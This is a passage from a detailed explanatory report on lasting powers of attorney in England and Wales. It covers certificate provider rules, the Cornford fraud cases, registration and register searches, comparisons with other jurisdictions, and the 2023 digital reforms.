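The exclusions cover family, employment and business, but not friendship with the attorney. Siân's oldest friend could certify Doreen's LPA if she had known Doreen for two years. Someone who expects a legacy in Doreen's will could also certify it, as long as they are not related to her. A colleague of Owen's is eligible too, because the exclusion covers his employees and business partners but not people who share an employer with him.

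The care home exclusion is also narrow. It applies only to the home where the donor is living when she makes the LPA, and does not cover hospitals or agencies that send carers to people's houses. A carer whom Doreen employed directly could not certify, but one from an agency could, even if she visited every morning and was the person Doreen depended on most.

Any of these people could be a suitable choice. The agency carer, for example, may know better than anyone how good Doreen's memory still is. But a certificate provider who satisfies regulation 8 can still be close to the attorney or have something to gain.

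The regulation does require the donor to choose the certificate provider, which ought to help, but in practice it's hard to tell who chose. Someone who needs help with her money may well need help with the form, and the helper is often the person she is about to appoint as her attorney. Landmark Chambers' *Approach to assessing Lasting Power of Attorney capacity clarified* recounts that in *Public Guardian v RI*, the mother, who became one of her son's attorneys, had consulted the certificate provider first. She meant well, but a dishonest attorney could make the same introduction, and could keep looking until he found a provider who asked few questions.

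### The Cornford cases

In 2026 the Court of Protection had to decide whether a convicted fraudster could be a professional certificate provider. Regulation 8 doesn't mention criminal convictions.

Rose reports that in 2013 a court convicted a man then called Robert Clive Pannell of defrauding a company and its creditors, and sentenced him to five years in prison. He also received a seven-year ban on being a company director. In 2016 he gave the Insolvency Service an undertaking not to be a director until 2029, and changed his name to Robert Cornford. He has since been a company director in breach of both the ban and the undertaking.

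After his release he became a self-employed will writer and estate planner. He didn't need a licence because will-writing is not a "reserved" activity (one that only authorised lawyers may carry out). The government considered reserving it more than a decade ago. According to Legal Futures' *Will-writers face jail as new code of practice scheme goes live*, the Lord Chancellor, Chris Grayling, decided against it and suggested voluntary regulation and codes of practice instead.

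Cornford joined one of the voluntary bodies, and was a member from June 2020 to January 2023. The Society of Will Writers' *Our mission* describes a non-profit, self-regulatory organisation with over 1,700 members, which vets practitioners as one of its two main tasks. In emails to the OPG, its managing director, Anthony Belcher, wrote that the Society would not admit anyone who had committed fraud. But it did not ask applicants to disclose previous names or spent convictions. (A conviction becomes spent after a set period, and the person then no longer has to reveal it for most purposes.)

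Cornford's conviction was unspent throughout his membership and became spent only in November 2025, so the point about spent convictions doesn't explain what went wrong. By his own account, which the judge called "yet more dispiriting", nobody asked him about convictions or gave him a form to complete when he joined as an affiliate member. He also told the court that he later confirmed the conviction to Belcher face to face and kept his membership. In 2023, after the Society investigated a consumer's complaint, he cancelled his membership rather than follow its recommendations.

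A county court judge who was worried about Cornford's work alerted Judge Hilder, the senior judge of the Court of Protection, who ordered the OPG to investigate. This led to test cases about three donors whose LPAs dated from late 2020 or early 2021. All three had chosen Cornford for his supposed professional skills and not as a friend, and one had met him at a market stall.

Cornford argued that he had paid his debt to society and "should be allowed to rebuild my life". This deserves some sympathy, because the law on spent convictions exists to let people rebuild their lives. But when he signed these certificates, his conviction was still almost five years from being spent. The court also found him evasive about it. Hilder saw a "significant dissonance" between Cornford's view of himself and his criminal record, and noted that Cornford had been well aware of the advantages of joining the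 Society without a written application.

She held that a fraud conviction was incompatible with being a certificate provider and cancelled all six LPAs. The legal basis was presumably the requirement that a professional provider "reasonably considers" himself competent. Cornford had to judge, among other things, whether anyone was using fraud, and his conviction made it hard to call any confidence he had in his own competence reasonable. Hilder also warned the Society to fix the gap in its procedures if it "wishes to be taken seriously".

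Only professionals have to reasonably believe that they are competent to certify. A person who qualifies through acquaintance must have known the donor for two years and not be on the list of exclusions, and regulation 8 contains no other requirement about their character. So Cornford might have been eligible to certify for one of these donors if he had been their neighbour for two years. A court might well find a way to reject him, but it would need a different argument. It's also unclear how far the ruling extends to old or spent convictions, or to crimes other than fraud.

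### What happens to the donors?

The six LPAs failed because of who Cornford was, so even a donor who understood every page and acted freely would have lost her LPA. The court has another 24 cases to consider in light of the decision.

If a donor's LPA is invalid and she still has capacity, she can make a new one with a different certificate provider, which costs her money and leaves her without cover for some weeks. If she has lost capacity in the five or more years since she signed, her family will probably have to ask the court to appoint a deputy. Her attorneys, like those in *RI*, have legal protection for what they did before they knew that the LPA was invalid, but they must stop acting once they know.

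It's difficult to see what these donors should have done differently. Cornford had changed his name, so searching for it would not have helped, and he belonged to a professional body at the time, so asking about membership would not have helped either. Other donors may be in the same position without knowing it, because a society that doesn't ask about previous names can't be sure who its members are.

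The courts could have let an LPA survive if the donor had reasonably trusted the provider and there was good evidence that she understood the LPA. This gentler rule would spare some innocent people, but the evidence would often have to come from the disqualified provider, years later, about a donor who can no longer speak for herself. Attorneys would also have less reason to find a good provider if a bad certificate rarely invalidated an LPA. Still, the strict rule places the loss on the donor, whom it exists to protect and who is usually the least able to check. After the decision in *TA*, Wrigleys' *Considering the validity of existing LPA's* (2024) warned that LPAs people had made and filed away might turn out to be invalid.

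The Society of Will Writers had published its own guidance on the role. Chauhan's *Back to Basics* (2024) called the certificate provider an important safeguard and discussed *TA* as a lesson for practitioners. The advice is fine, but it came several years after Cornford signed his certificates. A society with voluntary membership can also do little about a practitioner who leaves. Leaving didn't stop Cornford from writing wills, whereas a solicitor who comes off the roll can no longer practise as one.

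### Are regulated professionals safer?

Cornford called himself a professional but had no statutory regulator, so his case is weak evidence about doctors or solicitors. Solicitors have also made serious mistakes with elderly clients. Hilborne (2026), in *Elderly client "did not understand" change solicitor made to will*, reports that a judge criticised a solicitor for failing to make sure that a man with Parkinson's disease understood a change to his instructions. That case was about a will, but an LPA certificate requires the same skill in checking a client's understanding. In *RI*, a professional's certificate turned out to be wrong.

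Some professionals are dishonest. *Solicitor jailed after £85,000 LPA fraud* (Today's Wills and Probate) describes Alison Griffiths, a wills and probate solicitor who stole from vulnerable clients. She received a 24-month prison sentence, and a disciplinary tribunal struck her off.

Regulation mostly adds a response after something has gone wrong. The tribunal could end Griffiths's career as a solicitor, whereas Cornford only had to cancel a membership. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) can also restrict non-solicitors who work for regulated firms. In a case involving an LPA that clients ordered in October 2024, a self-employed estate planning consultant agreed with the SRA that no firm it regulates may employ him without its permission.

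Clients of regulated solicitors also have somewhere to complain. In another judgment, about who should be allowed to act as a deputy, Judge Hilder considered a trust corporation outside full solicitor regulation. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *"Third sector" deputyship* quotes her list of what its clients would lack, which included a claim on the Solicitors Compensation Fund and the right to complain to the SRA or the Legal Ombudsman. Clients of an unregulated will writer probably lack the same protections. Donors who rely on a friend probably do too, but a friend like Helen isn't selling her services or claiming expertise.

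Restricting who may give the certificate cannot stop someone who is willing to forge a signature. Today's Wills and Probate's *Fake Will Writer Jailed For Defrauding Elderly Man* reports the case of Anthony McErlean, who had been in prison for faking his own death to claim the life insurance. Soon after his release, he posed as a will writer and cold-called a 94-year-old man. He then created an LPA that gave him control of the man's finances, forging the signature of a neighbour and friend whom the man trusted. If only solicitors could give certificates, he would have had to forge a solicitor's signature, which is riskier only if somebody checks it.

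### Scotland, Singapore and Ireland

Some other countries don't let friends certify. In Scotland, under the Adults with Incapacity (Scotland) Act 2000 and the regulations made under it, only a practising solicitor or advocate (the Scottish equivalent of a barrister) or a registered doctor may give the certificate. The certifier must interview the donor (called the "granter" in Scots law) immediately before the donor signs. English law has no such timing rule.

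The Scottish certifier must be satisfied that the granter understands the nature and extent of the power, and must have no reason to believe there is undue influence. To judge understanding, the certifier must either rely on their own knowledge of the granter or speak to someone else who knows the granter and name that person in the certificate. If Doreen lived in Perth, a solicitor who had never met her would have to speak to someone like Helen. The solicitor would know what to ask Doreen, and Helen could tell him whether Doreen's answers sounded like her.

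The Scottish rules on independence are looser than the English ones, though. The 2000 Act stops the attorney from certifying, but has no list excluding relatives, employees and care home staff. It seems to leave those conflicts of interest to professional ethics.

In Scotland, one document can cover both money and welfare, so a single interview may be enough. In *Re A* (Wills & Trusts Law Reports, 2023), a woman granted a combined power to her son and one of her daughters in May 2014. Her solicitor signed the certificate, and Scotland's public guardian registered the power about six weeks later.

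Singapore modelled its Mental Capacity Act 2008 closely on the English Act, and its certificate covers the same three matters, but the "certificate issuer" must be a practising lawyer, a psychiatrist, or a doctor whom Singapore's Public Guardian has accredited for the purpose. Since November 2022 donors have normally made their LPAs through a government website. The donor fills in the form and the attorneys accept their appointment online. The donor then visits the certificate issuer in person, who checks the donor's understanding and witnesses the signature. Because certificate issuers work through the official system, it is much harder for someone in Cornford's position to pass himself off as one.

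In Ireland the Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, whose main provisions took effect in April 2023, splits the work between a lawyer and a health professional. The lawyer must interview the donor and state that the donor understands the implications of the power, and that there is no reason to suspect fraud, coercion or undue pressure. The health professional must state that the donor has the capacity to understand the power. This avoids the argument in England about whether the certificate covers mental capacity, but it also means more appointments, probably more fees, and more people who can delay the process.

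Cornford and the certificate provider in *TA* would have been ineligible in all three countries. So would Helen, who discovered that Doreen had misunderstood her own form.

### Cost, access and knowing the donor

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing how often LPAs certified by friends and by professionals turn out to be invalid or lead to abuse. There also seems to be no study comparing outcomes in England and Wales with those in Scotland, Singapore or Ireland. Court cases can't show whether friends or professionals have the higher failure rate, because they include only the LPAs that somebody challenged and don't show how many certificates each group signs.

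The cost of a professionals-only rule is easier to estimate. The Office of the Public Guardian received over 1.58 million applications in 2025 to 2026, almost 6,300 per working day. Suppose, for illustration, that each certificate took a professional one hour and cost the donor £100. Professionals would spend about 1.58 million hours a year on certificates, the work of roughly a thousand full-time people, and donors would pay about £158 million. The extra cost would be lower, because some donors already pay for a professional and those who make both types of LPA could often cover both in one interview.

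A thousand full-time workers is not many across the legal and medical professions of England and Wales. The more serious problem is that the change would deter some donors more than others. Someone with savings and a family solicitor would hardly notice it. A widow on a small pension who can't easily leave the house might put off making an LPA, perhaps until it was too late, and her family would then have to pay to apply for a deputy. The change could do more harm than good if it prevented enough good LPAs along with the few bad ones.

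Friends and professionals also tend to miss different things. Helen would notice if Doreen, who has always been careful with money, suddenly wanted to hand it all to a man she met in March. A doctor meeting Doreen for the first time might not see anything odd in that, but is more likely to notice that she is covering for a poor memory with charm and stock phrases. The doctor can also refuse to sign more easily than Helen, who sees Doreen at choir practice and might find it very hard to tell a friend of nine years that she doesn't seem to understand the power of attorney.

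Paying a professional doesn't guarantee independence either. If Owen finds the solicitor, books the appointment and pays the bill, the solicitor may be tempted to treat Owen as the client. A professional can lose their licence, which ought to help, but the risk is small if nobody ever questions the certificate.

On this evidence, excluding friends altogether would be hard to justify, but there is a better case for tightening the professional route. Ministers could limit it to people with a statutory regulator, such as solicitors, doctors and social workers, and leave the two-year acquaintance route as it is. Donors like Doreen could still ask a friend to give the certificate for free. Donors who chose a provider for professional expertise could look that person up on an official register, which the people who relied on Cornford could not do. Honest will writers would lose some business or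 have to send their clients to someone else for the certificate, and some clients would pay more.

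## What does registration check, and who can see the register?

Once Helen has signed the certificate, Doreen Pugh's LPA goes to the OPG, whose staff have never met Doreen and receive only a form and a fee before deciding whether to register it. They check the paperwork closely but mostly rely on other people to tell them if something in it is untrue.

Suppose Doreen has completed a second form since Helen discovered her mistake about Owen. The new form requires both children to agree before they lend her savings or sell the bungalow, and lets each act alone on everything else.

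### Applying

Doreen can apply to register the LPA herself, or her attorneys can. Attorneys who must act jointly on everything have to apply together. Otherwise any one of them can apply, so Owen could send off the form without asking Siân.

The applicant posts the original form or a certified copy, including any blank pages, with a fee of £92. The government's page *Register a lasting power of attorney* gives the cost of registering both types as £184. A donor who earns less than £12,000 may get a reduction, and one on certain benefits may pay nothing. Only the donor's income counts, even if someone else applies.

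Before applying, the applicant must send a notice, form LP3, to each person to notify. The donor can name up to five such people, or none, and Doreen has named her sister Eirlys. The OPG then writes to whichever of the donor and attorneys did not apply. If Doreen applies, it writes to both attorneys, and if Owen applies alone, it writes to Doreen and Siân. The four-week wait starts when the OPG sends the last of these letters.

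The applicant, not the OPG, has to tell Eirlys. The applicant signs a statement that the notices have gone out, and *LP12 Make and register your lasting power of attorney* doesn't require proof of posting. The UK Parliament made it an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, to make a statement in the application knowing that it is false in an important respect. If Owen applied and never posted the notice, he would risk prosecution, but Eirlys wouldn't know there was anything to object to, and the OPG would have no reason to suspect him.

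The 2007 Regulations sometimes require another conversation with the donor. When attorneys apply to register the power, the OPG writes to tell the donor, and if it sees good reason, it must also arrange for someone to explain the letter in person, in a way that suits her. This might help a donor who can't follow official letters. But the OPG usually knows little about her beyond what is on the form, so it probably won't often notice when she needs this help.

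### How long it takes

The Office of the Public Guardian received 1,589,500 applications in the year to March 2026, including a record 11,645 in one day. Some people applied early to avoid a fee rise in November 2025, but applications didn't fall afterwards. By the end of March 2026, the register held 10,620,245 powers.

Registering a power and sending it back took an average of 45 working days, which missed the target of 40 but was faster than the previous year's 49. Forty-five working days is nine weeks, so the legal waiting period accounts for less than half of the total, and the rest is mostly queueing and processing. If Doreen had applied a week before her hip operation, Siân could not have used the LPA to pay the gas bill while her mother was in hospital.

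### Who can object

Doreen's own objection is the hardest to overcome. If her attorneys apply and she objects within three weeks, the OPG must not register the LPA unless the Court of Protection finds that she lacks the capacity to object. She has to give a ground, but the law doesn't restrict what it may be.

Like Eirlys, attorneys have three weeks to object. The government's page *Object to the registration of a power of attorney* says attorneys and persons to notify can make factual objections or object on "prescribed grounds".

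Factual objections concern events that the OPG can usually confirm from a document. For example, an attorney may have died, stepped down, divorced the donor or, if the LPA covers property, become bankrupt. The objector sends a form to the OPG, which refuses to register the LPA if it is satisfied that the objection is correct and that the event has ended the power. The applicant can then ask the court to overrule the OPG.

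The prescribed grounds include fraud, pressure on the donor, her lack of capacity to make the LPA, and an attorney acting against her best interests. These are harder to establish, so the objector has to apply to the Court of Protection with evidence. The objector must also tell the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG), which may otherwise register the LPA (OPG, 2016). Once the objector has done both, the OPG can't register the LPA until the court directs it to, even if the objection is weak.

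Suppose Doreen tells Eirlys on the phone that Owen has threatened to stop visiting her unless she signs. Eirlys has a proper ground for objecting and would pay no fee. But she would have to accuse Owen, her nephew, in court within three weeks, based on one phone call, and many people in her position would probably do nothing.

Relatives have no right to be told about an application simply because they are relatives. When KA, the donor in *TA v Public Guardian*, made new LPAs without her two sons, nobody had to tell them unless she had named them as persons to notify. An outsider who finds out can object in court, but must pay a fee unless they are exempt because of low income or benefits. The fee was £421 in July 2026, when 39 Essex Chambers' *Practice and Procedure* (2026) reported that court fees were rising.

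If Doreen had named nobody to notify and applied herself, the OPG would have written only to Siân and Owen before registering the LPA. They are the least likely to object because they are receiving the authority. A donor under pressure is also unlikely to name someone who might object, particularly if the person pressuring her is helping with the form.

### Mistakes in the form

The OPG's own checks are mostly for errors. The donor, the certificate provider and the attorneys must have signed in the right order, with witnesses where the form requires them. Anyone who makes a mistake has to cross it out, write the correction and initial it. If someone uses correction fluid, the OPG won't register the LPA, and the donor has to pay for a new one.

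Instructions to attorneys cause subtler problems. Doreen wants her children to agree on loans and on the sale of the bungalow, so she must appoint them "jointly for some decisions" and list those decisions on a separate sheet, which she signs before the main form. If she ticked "jointly and severally" and wrote in the instructions box that Siân and Owen must agree on loans, she would contradict herself, and the OPG might reject the form. She would have a similar problem if she appointed three attorneys jointly and severally and told them to decide by majority.

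Some instructions are clear but have no legal effect. Doreen cannot order her attorneys to pay a grandson's school fees, because this could conflict with their duty to act in her best interests. She can write that she would like them to pay, but they would probably still need the court's approval for such a large gift.

What the OPG must do depends on the kind of defect:

- If the form differs from the official one only in some trivial way, the OPG must accept it.
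- If someone hasn't made the LPA in the way Schedule 1 requires, the OPG must refuse to register it unless the court directs otherwise.
- If the LPA contains an instruction that would have no effect or would make the whole document invalid, the OPG must ask the court to decide. The court can remove the instruction and let the rest stand, or tell the OPG not to register the LPA.

The OPG must also refuse if the donor already has a deputy whose powers would conflict with the attorneys', unless the court directs it to register the LPA.

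Which?'s *Power of attorney fees rise this month* puts the number of rejected applications in the tens of thousands. For some mistakes, the OPG allows a second application within three months for £46. Rejection is a nuisance for a donor who can still sign a new form, but if she has lost capacity, her family may need the court to accept the LPA despite the mistake or to appoint a deputy.

The court can treat an LPA as if it were in the official form, even when it isn't, if it is satisfied that the people who signed it intended to create an LPA. Mental Health Law Online's *Re Helmsley (2009) COP 30/11/09* gives an example. A donor made two LPAs and on both forgot to tick a box confirming that her attorneys could act when she lacked capacity. The Public Guardian refused to register them. The attorneys applied to the court, which declared that it would treat both documents as if they were in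 the official form, and the Public Guardian had to register them.

This seems right, since hardly anyone makes an LPA without wanting it to work after they lose capacity. By contrast, the OPG registered KA's forms although her certificate provider had barely questioned her. The OPG can easily see a missing tick, which the court can forgive fairly easily, but it can't tell from the form that the certificate provider never had a proper conversation with the donor, which is much more serious.

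### What the OPG takes on trust

The OPG can see that there is a signature in Doreen's box, but not whether Doreen wrote it. It can work out from Owen's date of birth that he is over 18, if the date is correct. Anthony McErlean, the fake will writer, forged a neighbour's signature on an LPA, and a competent forgery with the right date beside it looks much like a genuine signature.

The parties to an LPA do not have to prove their identity. The law firm Clarke Willmott noted the lack of identity checks before the Powers of Attorney Act 2023 became law, and the part of the Act that lets ministers introduce them was not yet in force in April 2026. Guildhall Chambers' *Modernisation of lasting powers of attorney* (2022) described the OPG as otherwise relying largely on other parties to raise concerns.

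Checking signatures more closely might not help much, because the OPG generally has no genuine signature to compare them with. At a Ministry of Justice workshop on its reforms, attendees voted on what the OPG should verify, and none chose signatures.

The OPG also takes the certificate on trust. It can check that someone signed section 10 after the donor and before the attorneys, and gave a name and address. But the certificate's wording is already printed on the form, so Helen's certificate, given after a long private talk, would look the same as one from a provider who had asked a single question over the phone.

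So registration doesn't prove that an LPA is valid. In *Public Guardian v RI*, RD's invalid LPA stayed on the register for more than a decade.

### Does the OPG contact certificate providers?

Neither the 2005 Act nor the Regulations require the OPG to speak to the certificate provider before registering an LPA. *LP12* mentions only that professional providers may have to satisfy the OPG, "if later requested", that they have the necessary skills. Staff may ring a provider when a form looks odd, but the OPG doesn't seem to have published how often this happens.

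A routine call to every certificate provider would not be very expensive. At ten minutes a call and about 6,300 applications per working day, the calls would take roughly 1,050 hours a day, or the work of about 150 people. If each person cost £40,000 a year, the total would be £6 million a year, or about £4 per application. The real cost would be higher, because people don't always answer the phone and staff would have to follow up bad answers.

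The call would have been worth making in KA's case. Her certificate provider was quite open with the OPG when it investigated after registration. If someone had asked the provider before registration, KA might still have been able to make new LPAs with a better certificate. Providers who expected a call might also take more care and keep notes.

It would be less effective against dishonest people. An attorney who invents a certificate provider can supply a phone number too, and a practised fraudster would know what to say. Calls would also slow down a service that already misses its target. One suggestion at the Ministry of Justice workshop was to give certificate providers specific questions or a script for their conversation with the donor. That would be cheaper than calls and would help providers who want to do the job properly but don't know how.

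### Searching the register

Anyone can ask the OPG to search the register, for free and without the donor's permission. The searcher fills in a form with the donor's name, date of birth and address, and normally gets an answer within five working days. The name and date of birth must match the OPG's records, which makes it harder for strangers to find donors by guesswork.

The Office of the Public Guardian's *Public Guardian practice note (PN11)* lists what the register holds. If a neighbour who knew Doreen's date of birth searched it, he would learn that she has a property and financial affairs LPA, when the OPG registered it and whether it is still in force. He would also learn that Siân and Owen are her attorneys and how she appointed them to act. If she had restricted their powers, he would learn that restrictions exist, but not what they are.

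He would not find out who gave the certificate. A worried customer of Robert Cornford, the convicted fraudster, also could not use the register to find other LPAs that Cornford had certified, because a search starts from the donor. The OPG itself has to keep a copy of each LPA it registers, including the certificate.

The register also leaves out applications that the OPG is still processing, which is a serious limitation for a relative who suspects that something is wrong. If one of KA's sons had searched while the OPG was considering her new LPAs, he would not have found them. By the time they appeared in a search, he could no longer have objected to registration, and would have had to raise a concern with the OPG or go to court to challenge the registered LPAs.

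A searcher can ask for more than the register shows, but must explain why they need it and why they can't get it from the donor. The OPG considers the searcher's connection to the donor and whether disclosure would help or harm the donor. It shares extra information with public authorities that have safeguarding concerns, police investigating crime, and hospitals that can't find a patient's relatives, among others. Councils, police and NHS staff have a faster route and can get the contact details of those involved, according to the government's page *Urgent enquiries*.

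This seems a reasonable compromise between privacy and protection. Few people would want a neighbour to read their instructions about money or medical treatment. But there is a good case for telling close relatives about pending applications, because an objection at that stage could stop the attorney from getting the authority.

The register's accuracy also depends on the information that reaches the OPG. In *OPG* (*New Law Journal*, 2024), Stanyer complained that the register is not up to date. This may be partly because the OPG often relies on someone telling it that a donor has died or an attorney has stepped down.

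### How a bank checks an attorney's authority

Banks rarely need to search the register. Since July 2020 the OPG has run an online service called "Use a lasting power of attorney". When the OPG registers an LPA, it sends the donor and each attorney a reference number and an activation key, which they can use to open an account and add the LPA to it.

Suppose Siân wants to deal with Doreen's bank. She creates a 13-character access code beginning with V in her account and gives it to the bank. The bank enters the code and Doreen's surname in a companion service, "View a lasting power of attorney". *Using the View an LPA service*, the government's guidance for organisations, tells staff to check that the donor's full name matches their customer's and that the LPA is the right type for the decision. The bank then enters its own name and sees a summary of the LPA.

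A code gives the bank more detail than a public search would:

| Detail | Public search | Access code |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys' names and how they must act | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the LPA is still registered | Yes | Yes |
| Attorneys' addresses and dates of birth | No | Yes |
| Instructions to attorneys | Only whether restrictions exist | Yes |
| Choice about life-sustaining treatment | No | Yes |

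The online summary can show changes that a paper copy misses, which makes it safer in one important respect. If Doreen removed Owen as an attorney, his paper copy might still name him, but the bank would see the change online once the OPG had recorded it. The online summary also lets Siân and Owen deal with different organisations at the same time, without posting the one stamped original back and forth.

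The service covers only LPAs that the OPG registered on or after 1 January 2016. Attorneys under EPAs or older LPAs still have to show the paper document. A cautious bank could also ask for a register search to check that nobody had cancelled the power.

The code confirms that Siân is an attorney, but the bank has to check separately that the woman at the counter is Siân. The code also doesn't show whether Doreen still has capacity or, if she does, whether she has given permission. The Office of the Public Guardian's *Use a lasting power of attorney* (2020) leaves it to organisations to satisfy themselves that the attorney is acting properly, but a clerk who sees Siân for five minutes and never meets Doreen has little evidence for judging this.

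The service does let the family keep watch. Doreen can see when an attorney has created a code, and she and the other attorneys can see which organisation used it and when. If Owen gave a code to a lender that nobody had mentioned, Siân could find out from her own account and ask him why. After Doreen loses capacity, Siân may be the only person who would look. KA's daughter was her sole attorney, so once KA could no longer check the account, no other attorney could do it for her.

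## What do the digital reforms change, and how far have they got?

Siân can prove her authority to a bank online, but her mother still had to make the LPA on paper. Since 2013 donors have been able to fill in the form on a government website, but they must then print it, collect everyone's signatures in ink and post it to the OPG. Ministers want to move the whole process online and keep paper as an alternative. They consulted on this in 2021, and Parliament changed the law in 2023, but most of the changes are still not in force.

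### The 2021 consultation

In 2019 to 2020 the OPG received about 19 million sheets of paper and posted out about as many. Fees pay for this work, so the Ministry of Justice warned that they would have to rise unless the service became more efficient.

Paper forms also let people make mistakes that nobody notices until the form reaches the OPG. About 15% of that year's LPAs, roughly 140,000, had errors that meant people had to sign parts of the form again or start afresh. Most of these errors involved signing or witnessing. During the pandemic, for example, some donors left a signed form in the hallway for a neighbour to sign as witness, although the neighbour hadn't seen them sign.

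The consultation also reported that many donors misunderstood the roles of the people who signed their forms. In an online survey by the OPG, 49% of donors explained the witness's role incorrectly, and 42% thought the certificate provider was there to act as a witness. The second mistake is probably more dangerous, because a donor who makes it will look for someone willing to sign and may not expect questions. The ministry suspected that donors confused the roles because one person often does both, which some charities recommend to limit the number of people involved.

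The ministry considers a witness useful only if someone also verifies the donor's identity and the certificate provider establishes that she understands the LPA and consents to it. The existing process had no identity check, so a witness could truthfully confirm that a woman had signed as Doreen Pugh without knowing whether she was Doreen Pugh.

The ministry put forward three options: dropping the witness, letting the witness watch by video call, or replacing the witness with technology, which it preferred. A donor would sign electronically, and the system would record the time, the device, its internet address and its location. Such a record is easier to find later than a witness, and using it avoids the risk that the witness is colluding with the attorney. But it shows only that somebody used Doreen's account on a particular device, whereas a neighbour in the room would notice if Owen was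 signing in her place.

### What respondents thought of the witness

The consultation drew 313 responses, including 123 from members of the public. More of them opposed than supported each of the three options, as the Ministry of Justice reported in May 2022:

| Option | Negative | Positive | Neutral or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the witness | 198 | 57 | 34 |
| Witness by video call | 167 | 70 | 49 |
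| Replace the witness with technology | 127 | 75 | 80 |

These totals include 37 responses from a campaign organised by professionals, mostly solicitors, and all 37 were negative about every option. Without them, the result was much closer, with 90 respondents against replacing the witness with technology and 75 in favour. Members of the public supported it by 40 to 24, while individual professionals opposed it by 79 to 18. Professionals see more LPAs go wrong than most people do, but some also earn money from the present system, and a few respondents worried that a digital service would reduce professionals' income. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the figures are weak evidence of what donors in general would want.

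The ministry decided against simply removing the witness and said it would keep investigating a digital replacement. It was unenthusiastic about witnessing by video call, which had worked for wills during the pandemic, but an LPA needs signatures from at least two more people.

Many respondents feared that weaker witnessing would lead to more abuse. The ministry answered that the protection against abuse comes from the certificate provider's role, even when the same person is also the witness, and that this was the role to strengthen.

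### Merging the two roles

The ministry promised to investigate strengthening the certificate provider's role by having them watch the donor sign. They would then discuss the LPA with the donor at the same time as the signing. Another person, or some technology, would deal with the attorneys' signatures, because the ministry wanted the certificate provider's role to remain connected only to the donor.

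A merged role would have saved Doreen from completing a second form. It would also have ruled out the telephone call in *TA v Public Guardian*, at least if the certificate provider had to be in the same room.

Merging the roles of witness and certificate provider would be hardest on donors whose best certificate provider lives far away. A dishonest attorney would gain little, since the law already lets one person do both jobs. The greater risk is that people would treat the merged role as only witnessing. If 42% of donors already think that a certificate provider is a witness, some providers probably do too, and they might watch the donor sign and consider the job done.

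The merger also fits awkwardly with the plan to replace the witness with technology. If software can prove that Doreen signed, Helen has no reason to be there under the law on deeds, and ministers would have to require her presence only for the conversation. In 2022 the ministry was still looking into both ideas.

### Objections from the Law Society and practitioners

Besides disagreeing with the ministry about mental capacity, the Law Society wanted certificate providers to declare that they understand their role and may have to appear before the Court of Protection. It also argued that a provider must take "some positive step", such as asking relevant questions, rather than presume that the donor understands. The ministry agreed with the second point and said it was considering set or example questions, and a way for providers to record their assessment and send it to the OPG. It didn't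 take up the declaration, which seems a pity, because a declaration would be easy to add and would alert people who thought they were only witnesses.

Some respondents wanted all certificate providers to be professionals. The ministry refused because of the cost to donors, and added that a friend may be better placed to spot pressure. It also cited user research suggesting that non-professionals take the role seriously. This evidence is fairly weak, because people may exaggerate their diligence to researchers.

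Practitioners had more success defending the LPA's status as a deed. They pointed out that people have 12 years to bring a claim under a deed, compared with six under an ordinary contract, and that an attorney who signs deeds for the donor, as in a house sale, needs a power that is itself a deed. The ministry promised that LPAs would remain deeds or be treated as deeds in law.

Solicitors also objected to any rule that would force them to use the digital service, since many of their clients prefer paper. The ministry said it would first try to connect the service to the software that law firms already use, but it wanted a power to compel regulated legal professionals to use it if too few switched.

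### The 2023 Act: applying and correcting mistakes

The *Powers of Attorney Act 2023* received Royal Assent on 18 September 2023. Its main changes apply once the donor wants to register. It leaves the three matters in the certificate unchanged and doesn't combine the roles of certificate provider and witness, although ministers could probably still combine them by regulations.

Only the donor will be able to apply to register the power. At present Owen could post the form without asking Doreen, perhaps years after she signed it, when she had changed her mind. The new rule would prevent this unless he impersonated her.

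The danger is that a donor might sign an LPA and lose capacity before applying to register it. Suppose Doreen signs in March and has a severe stroke in June, before she has applied. Siân could still apply today, but under the Act she couldn't, and the family would probably need a deputy. In the consultation, 79 of 279 respondents said that they or the people they support would delay registration, mostly because the donor might want to change the LPA first.

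Parliament reduced this risk by allowing the donor to apply before everyone has signed. The OPG would then seek the remaining signatures, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Powers of Attorney Bill Explanatory Notes* (2023). If the online service combines signing and applying in a single step, donors will have almost no time between the two in which to lose capacity. That doesn't help people who have signed a paper form but not registered it when the law changes. The Lord Chancellor can make transitional rules for them, and should, because otherwise some will find out too late that their attorneys can no longer apply.

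The OPG's new duty to help complete a form should also save many donors from starting again. Professional Paraplanner's *Tens of thousands of lasting power of attorneys rejected every year* (2026) reports 48,945 rejected applications in 2024 to 2025 and a provisional 39,781 the following year. The second figure is about 2.5% of the applications the OPG received. The OPG could ask Owen to sign if he has forgotten, and an online form could prevent him from signing before Helen.

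Regulations will determine how much the OPG can correct, but it can't supply a valid signature for a donor who has already lost capacity. Helen's opinion covers the moment when Doreen signed, so if Doreen has to sign again six weeks later, Helen should talk to her again. A service designed to fix errors quickly might skip this second conversation.

### Notices and identity

Under the Act, the OPG will notify the donor, every attorney and every person to notify once it has an application and the LPA appears to be properly made. The applicant will no longer have to notify that last group, so Owen couldn't hide the application from his aunt Eirlys by failing to post her notice.

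This helps only if Doreen has named Eirlys. The ministry acknowledged that most donors name nobody, but it refused to make naming someone compulsory because isolated people might then be unable to make an LPA. The Act also lets a donor ask the OPG not to notify someone she has named, if special circumstances justify it. That could protect a donor from a violent relative, but it could also help an attorney who is pressing the donor not to let her sister know. The OPG will therefore need to ask the donor for her reasons, preferably when the attorney isn't there.

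In the consultation, 250 of 283 respondents wanted identity checks for the donor, 231 for attorneys and 185 for the certificate provider. The ministry committed to checking the donor and the certificate provider but was less sure about attorneys, since banks already check them when an attorney uses an LPA. The Act lets ministers require checks on anyone named in the LPA or involved in the application. If someone doesn't meet the requirements, the OPG must not register the LPA unless the court directs it to.

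These checks should make forgery harder. Anthony McErlean, the fake will writer, forged the signature of his victim's neighbour, but producing the neighbour's passport as well would have been harder. The checks would have been much less use against Robert Cornford, whose case Rose reported. Cornford had changed his name, but he used the new one openly and could presumably have proved it. The ministry ruled out criminal record checks on attorneys because donors are entitled to make unwise choices. That argument is weaker for certificate providers, whose purpose is to protect the donor.

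Identity checks also would not have changed the result in *TA* or *Public Guardian v RI*, where the people involved were who they said they were.

The checks may also exclude donors who have no passport or driving licence, many of whom are old. The ministry intends to offer several ways to prove identity, possibly including an interview with someone who can vouch for the donor. Helen would need to prove her identity too, and a friend who was willing to talk and sign a form may be less willing to upload her passport.

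### Objections and proof

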